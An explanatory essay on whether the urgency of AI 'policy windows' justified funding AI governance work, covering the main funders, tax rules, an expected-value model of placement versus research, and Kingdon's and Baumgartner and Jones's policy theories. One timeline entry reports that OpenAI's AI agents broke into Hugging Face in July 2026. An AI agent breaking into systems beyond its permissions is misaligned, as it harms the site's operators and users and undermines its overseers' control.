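# Policy-window urgency as a reason to fund AI governance capacity

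## The funders, the kinds of work they paid for, and the main dates

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organisation that directs the giving of wealthy donors, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasons for the grant and describes it as large compared with earlier ones. It became the first large philanthropic grant intended to improve how governments handle artificial intelligence (AI).

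Since then a small group of funders has paid for AI think tanks, fellowships in government offices, draft AI policies and campaigns about AI. They have done so partly because they think that very powerful AI may come soon, that governments will be open to good advice only briefly, and that people and ideas must be ready before then. This is the urgency argument for quickly building AI governance capacity, meaning the organisations, trained people, draft policies and relationships that let governments make AI policy and carry it out.

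### The terms

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a late 2020 post from Open Philanthropy, defines AI governance as the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions that shape what AI does to society, including the practices of companies as well as the acts of governments. Within this field, the organisation cares about work that could improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. This definition of transformative AI covers any kind of system with an effect that large. A few narrow systems could in theory qualify if they ran parts of American and Russian nuclear command and so caused a war, which the post describes as possible and its author hopes is very unlikely.

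Open Philanthropy's timelines, meaning its beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, have grown shorter. In 2020 it wrote of advanced capabilities coming into use over the coming decades. Its later *Request for proposals* for governance projects gave 15 years as an example of how soon AI systems could do catastrophic harm. By September 2026 the organisation had been renamed Coefficient Giving, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now thought transformative AI might be only a few years off. These statements concern different events, so they don't form a single series, but the periods they give get shorter. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he had half expected progress to slow each year, and that people with short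 timelines had predicted better than he had. He added in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation can also feed bubbles.

A policy window is a limited period in which a government is unusually ready to act on an issue. The political scientist John Kingdon made the term familiar in the 1980s. Open Philanthropy began its 2020 post with a case that shows what funders hope to achieve in such a period. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its soil, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation, which led to a report on the Soviet arsenal by Ash Carter and others. Carter presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that November, and Nunn later recalled that they had built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. By 2013 the senators' programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 warheads. However, their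 staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, so it is hard to say how much of this resulted from the foundations' funding. Open Philanthropy used the story only to show that governing a technology can have very large effects, and said it was not suggesting that AI resembles loose warheads.

### Who pays

Most of the money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of Good Ventures' partnership with GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities. It investigates and recommends grants, which Good Ventures usually funds. In November 2025 it was renamed Coefficient Giving, which was meant to signal that it now serves several donors, though Good Ventures still supplied most of the more than $1 billion it directed that year. Other donors supplied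 a little over $200 million. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the couple's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion given so far, and that the organisation was on course to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund relies on part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, rather than a large permanent staff of grantmakers. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it gave about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI. The Hewlett Foundation, an older and more general philanthropy, came to the field through cybersecurity. Its grant record *Georgetown University* lists $2 million over two years, from November 2019,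 for a CSET programme on AI and cyber operations.

The best recent count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a public grantmaking platform, which is current to 1 November 2026. It puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $409 million, about 72% of the total, while the other listed funders together gave under $160 million. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of roughly $1.85 billion, or 54%. Many of the entries are estimates, some money appears in two rows, and the count covers all AI safety work, including technical research unrelated to government.

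Much of the fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 54% depends on $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI and that by November had published no list of its grants in this area. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are listed in separate rows but share a donor, Moskovitz, who provided $29 million of the $63.1 million the Fund recommended in its main round of 2026. A July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had attracted few large donors from outside the field.

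Relying on a few funders matters more in AI policy than in, say, distributing mosquito nets, because officials and journalists ask who pays for advice. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges this. It argues that right-of-centre groups do better with funders whom others recognise as right-of-centre, and that groups working on European policy do better with European funders. Some conservative organisations that might do useful work on AI policy were a poor fit for Good Ventures, and many of the strongest grantees wanted less than half their income from any one source. Manifund notes that in October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default give away their equity in any AI company they invest in, to keep their policy funding independent of companies that policy might affect. The OpenAI Foundation is in a different position because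 it holds a stake in OpenAI.

The share of this money that goes to governance is harder to establish. According to its September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and the technical safety team alone gave $157 million in 2025. The $1 billion is therefore a poor measure of policy spending.

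### What the money buys

Open Philanthropy's 2020 post lists 37 grants since 2015 that had at least some governance purpose, 17 of them from 2020. The organisation judged 22 of the 37 to be more than 90% about governance. Most recipients were universities and think tanks.

**Research** is work on what the policy should be. Open Philanthropy put it first in 2020 because of "sign uncertainty", or uncertainty about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy wrote that such doubts were often enough to keep it from pursuing a goal, which gave it a reason to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing.

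**An institution** is an organisation with its own staff, reputation and budget that can answer questions nobody had thought of when the grant began. It takes years to build. The Georgetown grant was unusual by the standards of the later call for proposals, which sets a higher bar for unrestricted support than for single projects and normally starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for a year or two.

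**Placement** means paying for or arranging jobs in government or think tanks for people with AI expertise. The call lists one such scheme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship, among the training programmes it might support. Berger explained to Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators can later hire the people who have it.

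**Shelf-ready proposals** are policies drafted in enough detail that officials could adopt them at once when a window opens. The call has a nearly identical category, "policy development", for proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. Its examples of technical and company rules include protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), incident reporting and outside audits.

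**Advocacy** is work to persuade officials, legislators or voters to adopt a policy. The call has no category for it. In 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote of funding "research and advocacy", but its examples were two reports on how to gain assurance that advanced AI systems are reliable, which most people would call research. Tallinn's stated priorities are more like a campaign platform, and Manifund's list of them includes certification of datacentres, speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

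A single grant often pays for several kinds of work. CSET's founding goals included producing analysis, developing practical policy options, and preparing staff and students for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* tries to separate capacity building from direct work in a field, but notes that many projects will include both. Any claim that most of the money went to research or to advocacy therefore depends on how one classifies the mixed cases.

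### Why tax law matters

American tax law makes the first four purchases easier for a foundation than the last. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pays no income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying (trying to influence legislation) may not be a substantial part of its activities. Most public charities can choose to replace the "substantial part" test with a numerical limit on lobbying spending. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year, plus a percentage of further spending that falls in steps to 5%, with a cap of $1 million.

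Private foundations, which are 501(c)(3) organizations typically funded by one family or company, have less room to lobby. A foundation owes a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying or earmarks for a grantee's lobbying. It can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies within its own limit.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby for its cause without limit. It can also take part in elections, so long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction.

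Much activity that looks political does not count as lobbying. A think tank may publish nonpartisan analysis that supports or opposes a bill, provided it sets out the facts fairly and does not urge readers to contact legislators. Its staff may give technical advice to a congressional committee that requests it in writing, and may press an agency to change a regulation, since a regulation is not legislation. Research, fellowships and most policy drafting fit within these rules, but a campaign to pass a bill does not. Rich individuals can pay for such a campaign themselves by giving to a 501(c)(4) and forgoing the tax deduction, and those gifts will not appear among a foundation's grants. Public grant lists are also incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient's database omitted its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a research organisation called Resolution.

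### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts to fund AI safety, by Coefficient Giving's own account |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $55 million for CSET |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| October–November 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models |
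| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws, a step towards preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws) |
| July 2026 | AI agents from OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models |
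| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving reports that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in the year |
| November 2026 | US midterm elections |

### The question

Was urgency a good reason to spend this money? Did it push funders towards work with quick results, such as placement and advocacy, and away from slow research on how a regulator would operate? Some advocates complain instead that research got too much money.

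The premise is disputed. Some sceptics doubt that transformative AI is close. Others accept that it may be, but doubt that a missed window stays shut or that a hurried policy outlasts the government that made it. The funder did not rest its case on urgency alone. In 2019 Open Philanthropy justified the Georgetown grant by the value of good advice to policymakers "over the long run", and worried that drawing attention to AI might bring on regulation too early. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving used "narrow window of opportunity" to mean a period when donors could still make an unusual difference. The 2026 post that announced the rush to spend also says that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were far off. If that is right, good results from these grants would not show that the deadline was real.

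## The urgency argument worked through as a calculation

The urgency argument combines five claims: that transformative AI may come soon, that governments will act on it in a short window, that capacity takes years to build, that early rules persist, and that money that arrives late cannot make up for lost time. Different people have made these claims with different degrees of confidence. Calculations based on them favour fast work in some cases and slow work in others.

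### The five claims and who makes them

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, estimated with moderate confidence that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and with high confidence that it had at least a 1% chance. Philanthropy had often taken a very long time to pay off, so he thought philanthropists should consider even a 20-year window "urgent" and start slow work at once. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that the 10% estimate had felt very bold at the time, and said it now seemed accurate or even conservative.

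Forecasts from outside the funders vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked and revised it. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level general AI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The RAND team rated the shift towards earlier dates a robust signal and any particular date a weak one. None of these events is quite the same as transformative AI, which funders define by its effect on the world.

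Open Philanthropy's 2019 case for the Georgetown grant was that if AI research kept moving quickly, "demands for government action will become more frequent". It did not predict one decisive burst of action. *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong for people who work on AI policy, comes closer to describing one. It compares the present to the weeks before the pandemic took over politics, and warns that AI could become the most important issue in the world just as suddenly. In past crises there was "no time to think", so officials used the plans and advisers they already had.

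Readers of the essay disagreed about whether that moment had already come. One asked whether the window was open now, and another thought it was not. The second reader thought a real window would look like the 1929 stock market crash, the attack on Pearl Harbor or perhaps the launch of Sputnik. That reader also noted that the New Deal came three and a half years after the crash. If AI policy followed that pattern, a funder would still have time to build something after the shock.

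The point funders make most plainly is that capacity takes years to build. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that society has to meet the new challenges "on a deadline", yet AI safety lacks the tens of thousands of researchers that climate science has and the decades of institutional knowledge behind nuclear safety. Karnofsky described supporting new fields and institutions as "necessarily slow". The length of the Georgetown grant reflected Open Philanthropy's view that a new centre needed a long commitment to get started.

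The claim that early rules persist has less argument behind it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that government action could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee. That implies lasting effects but doesn't show that the rules themselves last. People who urge donors to give early often also argue that whoever first supplies the terms in which officials think about AI has an advantage over those who come later. President Biden's order on AI lasted about fifteen months, so some early rules do not persist.

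If early rules persist, early mistakes do too. The LessWrong essay uses the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The US government wrote existing proposals for intelligence reform into law, which the essay tentatively marks as good, and picked Iraq as an enemy because of past history, which the essay marks as bad. Ideas that were ready beforehand shaped both decisions.

The claim that late money cannot buy time is more about trust than staff numbers. Even if a funder can hire ten analysts in a month, it cannot give them five years of working with congressional offices. The essay's plan for a crisis works best for people who already know the important officials, their staffers and "their staffers' staffers".

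### One window

Suppose a funder can make one of two grants. Grant A pays for placement, which is ready after one year and adds 1 unit of benefit in any policy window that opens after that. Grant B pays for research on institutions, such as how a regulator would test AI models and whom it would employ. This research is ready after five years and adds 3 units in any window that opens from then on. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what either kind of work is worth.

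Suppose also that exactly one window opens, at some time after the first year, and let *p* be the probability that it opens after year 5. Then:

expected value of A = 1

expected value of B = 3 × *p*

B is better when 3*p* is greater than 1, so when *p* is greater than 1/3. If *p* is 20%, A scores 1 and B scores 0.6, so the funder should choose placement. The threshold is the value of A divided by the value of B. If research were worth 5 units, the two grants would tie at 20%. If it were worth 2, it would be better only if the window had a more than even chance of coming late.

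Timelines affect the model only through *p*, and only loosely, because the policy window can close before transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years has to set *p* close to zero, since the decisions that matter most will be past by year 5. But someone who expects it in 2047 might also set *p* low, if they think Congress will legislate after the next accident and then lose interest. A forecast of transformative AI therefore sets an upper limit on *p* but gives a funder little information about how far below that limit *p* is.

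If the window opens within the first year, neither grant is ready, so the model supports using the people and plans that already exist. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much institutional preparation, but they still treat this as a reason for urgency.

### More than one window

Now keep the 20% chance that the first window comes late, but suppose that an early window leads to a second, late one half the time. There is an 80% chance of an early first window, so the chance of a late second one is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Placement scores in every window and research scores only in the late ones:

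expected value of A = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4

expected value of B = 3 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.8

Research is now the better choice, even though the first window is as likely to come early as before. The rule is still that research is better only if late windows make up more than a third of the windows the funder expects. Their share was 20% with a single window, and the possible second window raises it to 0.6 out of 1.4, or 43%. With the other numbers fixed, research becomes the better choice when the chance of a second window passes 25%.

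Much of the disagreement about urgency is therefore about whether windows recur, which political scientists have theories about. Even *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* doesn't depend on there being only one window. When a reader suggested that now might be the time to push for policies, the reply was that it was a good time for advocacy and that "at least one bigger shock" probably lay ahead.

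The claim that early rules persist favors placement. If whatever a government does in the first window halves the value of what funders can achieve in the second, the second window adds 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B, and both grants score 1.2. If early rules constrain later choices more than that, placement again scores higher. Recurring windows help slow research only to the extent that governments are willing to reopen their first decisions.

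Staff turnover matters too. If everyone placed in a government office has left by year 5, placement scores only in early windows.

| Case (20% chance that the first window opens after year 5) | A: placement | B: research on institutions |
|---|---|---|
| One window only | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| An early window leads to a late one half the time | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, but early rules halve the value of the second window | 1.2 | 1.2 |
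| An early window leads to a late one half the time, and placed staff have left by year 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The model simplifies by treating the two grants as rivals. A finished plan for a regulator may achieve nothing if nobody in office understands it, and well-placed staff may have little to offer without research to draw on. The model also gives every dollar the same effect, so the best choice is always to put all the money into one grant. A funder has reason to split its money when the first few placements or studies do more good than later ones. Coefficient Giving divides its effort by timeline to some extent. Its staff page *Claire Zabel* describes a Short Timelines Special Projects team, which looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon.

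### When success might do harm

The model assumes that each grant either helps or does nothing, but a grant could also do harm. Uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm shaped the strategy that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, set out in its 2020 post. His examples included regulation and speeding up AI development in general. Faster development might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, but it would also leave less time to build and test safeguards.

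Muehlhauser put numbers on this in a footnote. He imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of having roughly no effect and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is:

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000

He then imagined a second $1 million grant with the same 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, a 40% chance of no effect, and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

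(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000

The second grant is twice as likely to do a large good as a large harm, and it is worth half as much as the first. Muehlhauser added that this was normal cost-benefit analysis. The difference matters because funders set a minimum benefit per dollar. If the minimum lies between the two results, the funder makes the first grant and turns down the second, though both have the same chance of success. Open Philanthropy had long accepted that many of its grants would fail in the hope that a few would succeed hugely, an approach it calls hits-based giving. Muehlhauser argued that this approach can tolerate more failures that do nothing than failures that do damage. He had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants to machine learning researchers working on AI safety.

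The same risk changes the comparison between placement and research. If placement does harm half as often as it does good, and the harm is as large as the good, its value with one window falls from 1 to 0.5. Research is then worth more, at 0.6, even though the window has only a 20% chance of coming late. Research is ahead whenever harm is more than two-fifths as likely as benefit. This comparison favors research because it assumes that five years of study cannot lead to bad advice.

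Short timelines make the decision more important and bring it closer, but they don't show whether a given policy would help, and they leave less time to reverse a mistake. It would help more to learn the sign first, meaning whether a grant would do good or harm. In Muehlhauser's second example, a funder who could find out beforehand which grants would do harm would skip them, and the expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. Perfect knowledge of the sign is therefore worth up to 20 units for one such grant, and up to 200 for ten grants that depend on the same question, but only if it arrives before the funder has to choose. The calculation therefore favours quick research into which goals are good much more than a five-year study that ends after the window has closed.

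Open Philanthropy's choices in 2020 fit this reasoning. Besides research into which goals were worth pursuing, it funded scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments, all of which can keep their value when the funder changes its mind about policy. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals because his expectations were still "in a great deal of flux". He thought even the existing work he singled out as helpful had probably improved the odds only slightly, and he typically had some doubt about whether its effect was positive.

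By 2025 Open Philanthropy was more specific. Berger and Oehlsen named proposals they found valuable, including California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, which would both require large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices. They were still substantially uncertain about how different policies would affect risk, and were typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst cases. Five years of research may have settled some of the doubts of 2020, but AI had also changed a great deal, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

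Karnofsky worried in 2016 that anyone funded to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which would raise the chance of premature regulation. But he thought premature regulation was already a real risk. He wanted institutions that could judge in public when governments should step in, even if for years they concluded that governments shouldn't. Building that capacity early would then help prevent bad rules as well as produce good ones.

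### Giving now or later

The case for waiting starts from the same uncertainty, since a funder that waits will know more about the technology, which policies help and which organisations do good work. In 2016 Karnofsky saw few projects that were ready for money, so he planned to spend senior staff time on the field before committing large sums. He admitted that work on such a distant and unknown technology "could easily be futile". Sarma and colleagues add the cost of what the money could have done elsewhere. They also list harms from early or badly designed regulation that are easy to overlook, such as compliance costs that favour large companies over startups and research that never begins.

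The usual answer is that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent downside is that a government trained its experts and built its testing facilities sooner than it had to. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument but warn that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of spending on precaution, because anyone can defend one more grant by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

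A donor who waits five years and invests $1 million at 5% a year will have about $1.28 million, which is a fairly small gain. A change in what the money can buy may matter much more. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety were on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, a common simplification, a dollar given in 2024 did about six times as much as a dollar given in 2026. But the supply of good projects also grew, so this estimate is too high, perhaps by a lot. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that it saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because progress in AI had brought in qualified researchers and increased the political appetite for advocacy.

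Coefficient Giving's own record also offers an example of the harm from waiting. It was slow to act on the view that more capable AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was trying to catch up. It was glad that another fund had moved earlier. In technical research, a late funder can at least hire people and buy computing power. A late start in policy work is probably harder to repair, because officials must decide whom to believe.

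The strongest reason for giving early is that trust takes years to build, but a funder can sometimes avoid the wait by backing someone who already has it. Open Philanthropy's confidence in the new Georgetown centre rested heavily on its director, Jason Matheny, a former senior intelligence official whom people in defence and policymaking already respected. Such people are scarce, though, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

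False alarms can also reduce the trust that urgent appeals depend on. *You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* warns anyone who acts on a supposed crisis that "if you're wrong, you're really wrong", and that a false alarm would make officials less willing to listen to everyone else in the field. It expects the fear of being wrong to make people act too late. It recommends putting some bets on longer timelines while keeping a detailed plan for very short ones.

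Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing work that would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. This work is also less likely than a particular regulation to do more harm than good, because it leaves the choice of rules open. For decisions that depend on timing, they propose setting in advance the evidence that would change the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A funder could use the same triggers to move money from slow research to placement, without first settling when transformative AI will arrive.

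## Two theories of why policy changes in bursts

The value of slow research depends largely on whether policy windows recur and how long a funder has to wait between them. Two well-known theories in political science bear on this. John Kingdon's multiple streams theory is about how a problem, a proposal and willing politicians come together for a short time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory is about why a policy can stay almost the same for decades and then change a great deal at once. Both start from the fact that officials can attend to only a few issues at a time, but they support funding different things.

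### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon published his theory in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after about 240 interviews on US health and transport policy. He thought that identifying a problem, working out the options, and choosing one happen separately and in any order, in three "streams", rather than as steps that officials and their staff follow to find the best option.

In the problem stream, officials notice a few of the many conditions they could worry about. A disaster can quickly draw their attention to an issue. But Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that a crisis often fails to hold officials' attention unless it confirms a worry they already had.

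In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups work on proposals. Specialists criticise an idea, combine it with others and cut its cost until most of them can accept it, a process Kingdon called softening. The ideas that last tend to be workable, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Attention shifts much faster than proposals develop, so people often prepare a solution first and later look for a problem to attach it to.

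The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government or of the balance in Congress.

A policy window opens when the three streams can be joined, a step Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be politicians, lobbyists or leaders of interest groups, do the joining. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". When a bill looks likely to pass, they try to attach their proposals to it, as supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws did with the 2025 budget bill.

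Some policy windows open on a schedule, for example when a new government takes office or a law expires. Others follow unforeseen accidents. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, describe a 1998 study by Michael Howlett that used quantitative data on Canada to compare the two. Howlett found that routine windows, such as those that follow elections, were far more common than random ones. If the same is true elsewhere, a funder can schedule at least some of its deadlines in advance.

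Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Officials may think they have dealt with the problem, or may fail to pass anything and decide not to spend more effort on it. The event that drew attention may fade from the news, or the official who wanted change may leave. Sometimes nobody has a proposal ready. A funder can do the most about this last reason and little about the others. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone can use them.

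Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, quotes Kingdon's view that people who miss a policy window have to wait for the next one. He also thought that success on one issue could make another easier to win, because advocates can copy the argument. The deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s, for example, helped supporters of deregulating trucking and railways.

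### How health maintenance organisations reached the agenda

One of Kingdon's cases was the Nixon administration's adoption of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide medical care for a fixed annual fee instead of charging for each treatment. The problem was that by 1970 the cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes Congress had created in 1965, was rising quickly. The solution already existed, since Kaiser Permanente in California had sold prepaid care to the public since the 1940s. The politics were also favourable, because the Republican administration wanted something to offer on health while Democrats were pushing for national health insurance, which the administration opposed.

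The entrepreneur was Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor who ran a rehabilitation foundation. Early in 1970 he met health officials in Washington and proposed that the government encourage prepaid practices. He called them "health maintenance organisations" (HMOs), which made an old idea sound new and less like socialised medicine. The administration adopted the proposal within months, and in 1973 Congress passed a law to support HMOs.

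This case fits the theory well, but the politics around it may have other explanations. Sledge (2023) attributes the place of health insurance on Nixon's agenda to "policy escalation", in which work on one policy forces officials to deal with others connected to it. Nixon's staff were planning to replace the main welfare programme with a guaranteed minimum income, which raised questions about health insurance. On this account, officials reached the subject through their own reasoning and did not need a policy window.

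The programme also did much less than its supporters hoped. Three presidents and five Congresses worked on HMO legislation during the 1970s, and the publisher's account of Lawrence Brown's book describes the results as "very modest". Some observers thought HMOs would have done better without federal help. Ellwood met the urgency argument's standards because he had a ready proposal and the trust of officials, but getting the idea adopted did not determine how well the government would carry it out.

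In their overview of multiple streams research, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the result of coupling as agenda-setting, meaning that officials start to give an issue serious attention. Some researchers have extended the theory to the later stages of passing a law and running a programme. Cairney and Jones cite several studies in which a government adopted a vague solution and then had to fill in the details, sometimes at another level of government. Filling in the details can need its own coupling, and someone who has spent years working out how a regulator should operate may be more useful then than when the law passes.

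### Policy monopolies and new venues

Baumgartner and Jones's 1993 theory pays more attention than Kingdon's to the long periods when policy changes little. In many fields a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls policy, and a favourable public image of the issue helps the group keep control. Baumgartner and Jones called this a policy monopoly.

American nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a joint committee of Congress ran nuclear policy between them, and the public mostly associated it with progress and cheap electricity. In the late 1960s critics began to draw attention to accidents and waste. They also practiced venue shopping, taking their complaints to whichever courts, licensing hearings, state governments and other committees in Congress were most likely to agree with them. Each new venue brought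 more publicity, which drew in more officials who wanted a say. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. After 1978 American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, although rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity were also important reasons for this.

The theory attributes both stability and sudden change to limited attention. Officials leave most issues to specialists, who usually make small adjustments. When an issue reaches the president or Congress as a whole, people with no commitment to the old policy get involved and may change it drastically. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) extended this into a general model of "disproportionate information processing," in which governments respond too little to most signals and then very strongly to a few.

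Institutions make the pattern stronger because changing a law costs effort. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, write the response of an institution as

*R* = *βS* − *C*

where *S* is the signal from outside, *β* is the benefit from acting on it and *C* is the cost of reaching a decision. The institution does nothing until *βS* is greater than *C*. By itself this explains only delay. They argue that change is also large when it comes because supporters must mobilise a great deal of effort to overcome the obstacles, by which time the existing policy may be far out of date.

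Social Security, the US public pension system, shows how long the delay can be. Congress made major changes to it in 1939 and then only two very minor ones before 1950. Yet in those years Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform, commissions recommended it, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have raised money for the war, because workers would have paid in years before they drew a pension. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and covered many more people. Spending after inflation had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, and it grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the one after that.

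### The budget evidence

One such story could be an exception, so Jones and colleagues looked at large datasets on American government. For the federal budget, they combined the annual percentage changes in every spending category from 1947 to 2000, adjusted for inflation, into one distribution. It had a tall peak of changes close to zero, relatively few moderate changes, and many more very large ones than a normal distribution, or bell curve, would produce. If budgets responded smoothly to many independent pressures, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution.

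They measured this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Suppose that out of 100 programmes, 98 don't change, one grows by 10% and one shrinks by 10%. The average change is zero, the squared changes average 2 and the fourth powers average 200, so the kurtosis is 200 / 2² = 50. If 50 programmes grew by 1% and the other 50 shrank by 1%, the kurtosis would be 1.

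Jones and colleagues expected kurtosis to rise with the difficulty of making a decision. Voters can change their minds easily, while a new law needs both houses of Congress and the president. The results for some of their data sets were:

| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in House elections | 3.67 |
| Stock prices (Dow Jones index) | 7.63 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.18 |
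| Laws enacted | 23.81 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| Federal spending since 1800 | 59.55 |
| Spending authorised by Congress | 85.29 |

The results broadly match what they expected, but the order isn't exact. Hearings are easier to arrange than laws are to pass, yet they changed more unevenly. Executive orders, which the president can issue alone, were closer to newspaper coverage than to laws. Kurtosis also depends heavily on a few extreme cases, so Jones and colleagues left out changes above 1,000% and separately estimated the shape of each distribution. Budgets still had the heaviest tails. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) later compared the United States with Belgium and Denmark and found similar differences in all three countries, with resistance to change growing as a proposal got closer to a final decision.

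This is good evidence that large changes are more common than a bell curve predicts, but weaker evidence about AI regulation. The data on laws count how many Congress passed on each subject, not how much each one changed policy. The distributions also leave out the order of events, so they can't show whether a big change followed a crisis, a clever campaign or an election.

### What a funder would do with each theory

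A funder who accepts Kingdon's theory would pay for policy proposals well before officials want them, and would show early drafts to the staff and specialists whose support they need. They would also pay to place people in or near government, where it is easier to bring the streams together. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2017) similarly advises telling a persuasive story about the problem, having a solution ready, and adapting to each opportunity.

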